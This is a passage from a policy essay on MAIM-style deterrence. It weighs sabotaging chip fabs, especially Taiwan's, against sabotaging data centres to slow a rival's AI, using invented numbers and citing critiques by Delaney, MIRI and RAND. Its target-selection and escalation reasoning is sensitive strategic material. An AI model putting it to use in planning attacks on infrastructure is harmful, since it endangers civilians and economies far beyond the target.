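Attacking fabs would slow the growth of a rival's computing power by cutting its supply of new chips, whereas attacking data centres would reduce the computing power it already has.

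In this example with invented numbers, a country has AI chips with a total computing power of 100 units and adds 60 units a year. In one case, it gets no new chips. In another, it loses 40 units of its existing stock but keeps getting new chips.

| Time | No attack | New supply stops | 40 units of stock lost | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 year | 160 | 100 | 120 | 60 |
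| 2 years | 220 | 100 | 180 | 60 |
| 3 years | 280 | 100 | 240 | 60 |

Losing the 40 units reduces the country's computing power immediately, but the country is back to 100 units after eight months. Losing the supply has no effect on the first day, but after three years it leaves the country with little more than a third of the computing power it would otherwise have had. The loss of supply becomes the worse of the two after the first eight months.

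Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it delays American AI by at least six months. If computing power were all that mattered, that delay would require a loss of 30 units of stock in this example, or six months without new chips.

Losing fabs would do more harm if existing chips went out of use or if the country had been adding chips faster. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), points out that AI chips typically last only a few years, while a fab can make chips for many years. If a fifth of the chips went out of use each year, the country would have 51 units after three years with no new supply, compared with 198 without an attack. If it had been adding 150 units a year instead of 60, losing the supply would, after about three months, become worse than losing 40 units of stock.

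Better software would shorten the delay. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that sabotage would probably slow AI rather than stop it, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. The reader who replied to Delaney estimated this improvement at about threefold a year. At that rate, the country without new chips would take about 11 months longer to reach the level it would otherwise have reached after three years. The delay would be longer if researchers needed new chips to find those improvements. Companies would also still lack the chips to serve more customers.

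Attacking fabs would take longer to slow a rival's AI than attacking data centres, and probably too long for the emergency that MAIM describes. Hendrycks and Khoja expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence. A rival that had already begun one could continue on its existing chips, so an attacker that wanted to stop it quickly would have to target its data centres. Destroying fabs would make sense only well in advance, when the evidence of danger would be much weaker.

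### Who would be hurt

Destroying a data centre mainly hurts its owner and customers. The harm can reach many ordinary people, as it did when the 2026 strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites interrupted banking. But companies can often move their work elsewhere, and phone and car factories around the world keep running.

Losing Taiwan's fabs would affect all the factories that depend on their chips, including China's. A Chinese attack on American data centres would not deprive Chinese factories of chips, but it would still hurt them if it caused an economic crash that reduced American demand for their goods.

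Self-deterrence is therefore much stronger for fabs than for data centres. An American data centre's main protection is the prospect of retaliation by a nuclear power. In the rule's terms, a strike on it has a small L (the attacker's own loss) and a very large R (the expected retaliation). A strike on Taiwan's fabs has a large L, and R could also be very large if the United States went to war over the island.

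Self-deterrence would be weaker if the roles were reversed. China's leading-edge chips go mostly to Chinese customers, so an American attack on the fabs that make them would cut off little of the American supply. The greater risk to the United States would be Chinese retaliation, which could include cutting off supplies of mature chips and rare earths. None of the analyses discussed here works through this case, but it suggests that the economic shock protects Taiwan's fabs much better than China's.

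### Why China could lose more output but less AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that losing Taiwan would hurt Western AI more than Chinese AI. Yet in Bloomberg's model of a year-long blockade, China loses almost three times as large a share of its GDP as the United States does.

Both claims can be true because a country can lose a large share of its output but only a small share of its AI chips. GDP covers the whole economy, and China has far more factories that need chips or foreign customers. AI computing power depends on a much narrower group of chips, few of which reach China.

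To see how much the balance in AI could change, suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and adds 60 a year, all from Taiwan. China has 25 and adds 15 a year, 5 from Taiwan and 10 from its own plants.

| After three years | United States | China | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan keeps supplying chips | 280 | 70 | 4 to 1 |
| Taiwan's chips stop | 100 | 55 | 1.8 to 1 |
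| Taiwan's chips stop and so does China's own production | 100 | 25 | 4 to 1 |

Losing Taiwan cuts the American advantage by more than half, but the United States is still ahead after three years. China gains this much only if its own plants keep running. If other governments responded by cutting off foreign equipment and servicing, and Chinese production stopped completely, the American advantage would be the same as if nobody had attacked.

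The asymmetry also depends on policy. The more Chinese companies rely on the Nvidia H200 chips they buy under Washington's looser licensing, the more they would lose if Taiwan's plants stopped producing. New plants in Arizona will reduce the American loss, at least once companies can finish the chips there.

How a government weighs lost GDP against a narrower gap in computing power depends on its aim and on how much a rival's loss matters to it. Leaders who thought AI would decide which country dominated the world might care more about narrowing the gap.

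### Would anyone believe the threat?

Critics of MAIM have focused on credibility, red lines and escalation. Apart from a suggestion by MIRI about red lines, they do not apply these objections to fabs, so the discussion of Taiwan below is inference.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) divides the credibility of a threat into capability and will. Self-deterrence weakens will, the readiness to carry out a threat despite the harm to oneself. On capability, MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay an AI project. David Abecassis, who wrote the paper, had taken part in simulations of an AI race and had not yet seen even missile strikes halt development.

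RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the US government, has produced a similar critique. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an objection he and two RAND colleagues made earlier, that neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

This objection is weaker for Taiwan's fabs, which are fewer and much closer to China. But Washington could reasonably doubt that Beijing would be willing to shut down its own phone makers to slow American AI, especially if the attack only caused a delay. In the earlier example of a frightened state, an attack that left a 30% chance of domination was likewise not worthwhile.

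Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without permanently stopping a project. A rival determined to continue would have to divert money from research to protection, and a delay of some years would give governments time to agree on inspections. This argument is stronger for data centres than for fabs, because an attacker loses little by waiting for negotiations after delaying a data-centre project, but if it has destroyed Taiwan's fabs, its losses grow each year.

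They also say that MAIM does not require anyone to identify the saboteur, in answer to a criticism in Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Anonymity could remove most of the harm an attacker expects to suffer from sabotaging a data centre. It would not do so for an attack on Taiwan's fabs, because China would be short of chips even if nobody learned who was responsible.

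### Where to draw the line

A threat deters best when the other side knows what would trigger it. Delaney points out that AI development has no obvious equivalent of a nuclear launch, so a country could move towards superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. MIRI adds that a recursion would be a very late red line and might leave too little time to respond. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that governments could miss danger signs or mistake normal work for a threat.

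Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. Governments could also clarify their limits through talks, or through minor sabotage that served as a warning.

MIRI would prefer an earlier red line, perhaps at the making of advanced chips or at their concentration in data centres. Other countries can observe a fab more easily than they can judge an AI system's capabilities. But TSMC has made advanced AI chips in large numbers for years, so a line at chipmaking would have to apply to something new, such as output above an agreed limit. Those chips would also go to hospitals, banks and other users with no plans to build superintelligence, and MIRI accepts that its approach would delay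 some of AI's benefits.

Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI could ever be good enough to justify starting a war. A government that attacked fabs would have to accept an economic loss that was certain, based on a forecast about AI systems that did not exist yet.

### Could the conflict stay limited?

Delaney thinks China may reasonably fear that strikes on American soil would bring fierce retaliation. The United States might also mistake a conventional long-range missile for a nuclear one. Mazarr and his colleagues expect MAIM to make both sides watch each other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", so that a mistake could start a war.

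Attacking Taiwan's fabs instead of targets on American soil might look safer, but probably would not be, because it could lead to the escalation it was meant to avoid. The United States might well enter a war over Taiwan, and Delaney observes that strikes on American data centres would seem less outlandish once fighting there had begun.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics often blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence itself. They want governments to agree on increasingly severe responses, so each side has a chance to back down. Destroying fabs fits this plan badly because nobody can reverse it when a rival makes a concession, and it harms Taiwanese, Japanese and European companies that have no superintelligence project to give up. A Chinese quarantine that held back only AI chips would fit better, since Beijing could tighten or relax it while its own factories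 kept their supplies. Such a quarantine may be the main alternative to a strike for a government that wanted to slow American AI.

Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will delay AI by at least six months at about 25 percent. He multiplies a 70 percent chance that China would expect a United States with superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then carry out effective sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. These are personal judgments about sabotage in general. The figure for an attack on fabs would presumably be much lower, because China has cheaper and faster options.

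The RAND papers propose making attacks less tempting instead of threatening to carry them out. Mazarr proposes that China and the United States promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States make its own systems better able to survive an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry. For chips, resilience would mean more leading-edge fabs outside Taiwan, so that an attacker could do less damage to American AI. But this conflicts with the advice in *The Closing Window* to keep chipmaking concentrated. Spreading out the fabs would make them less attractive targets, but would also make it harder for governments to limit AI by agreement.
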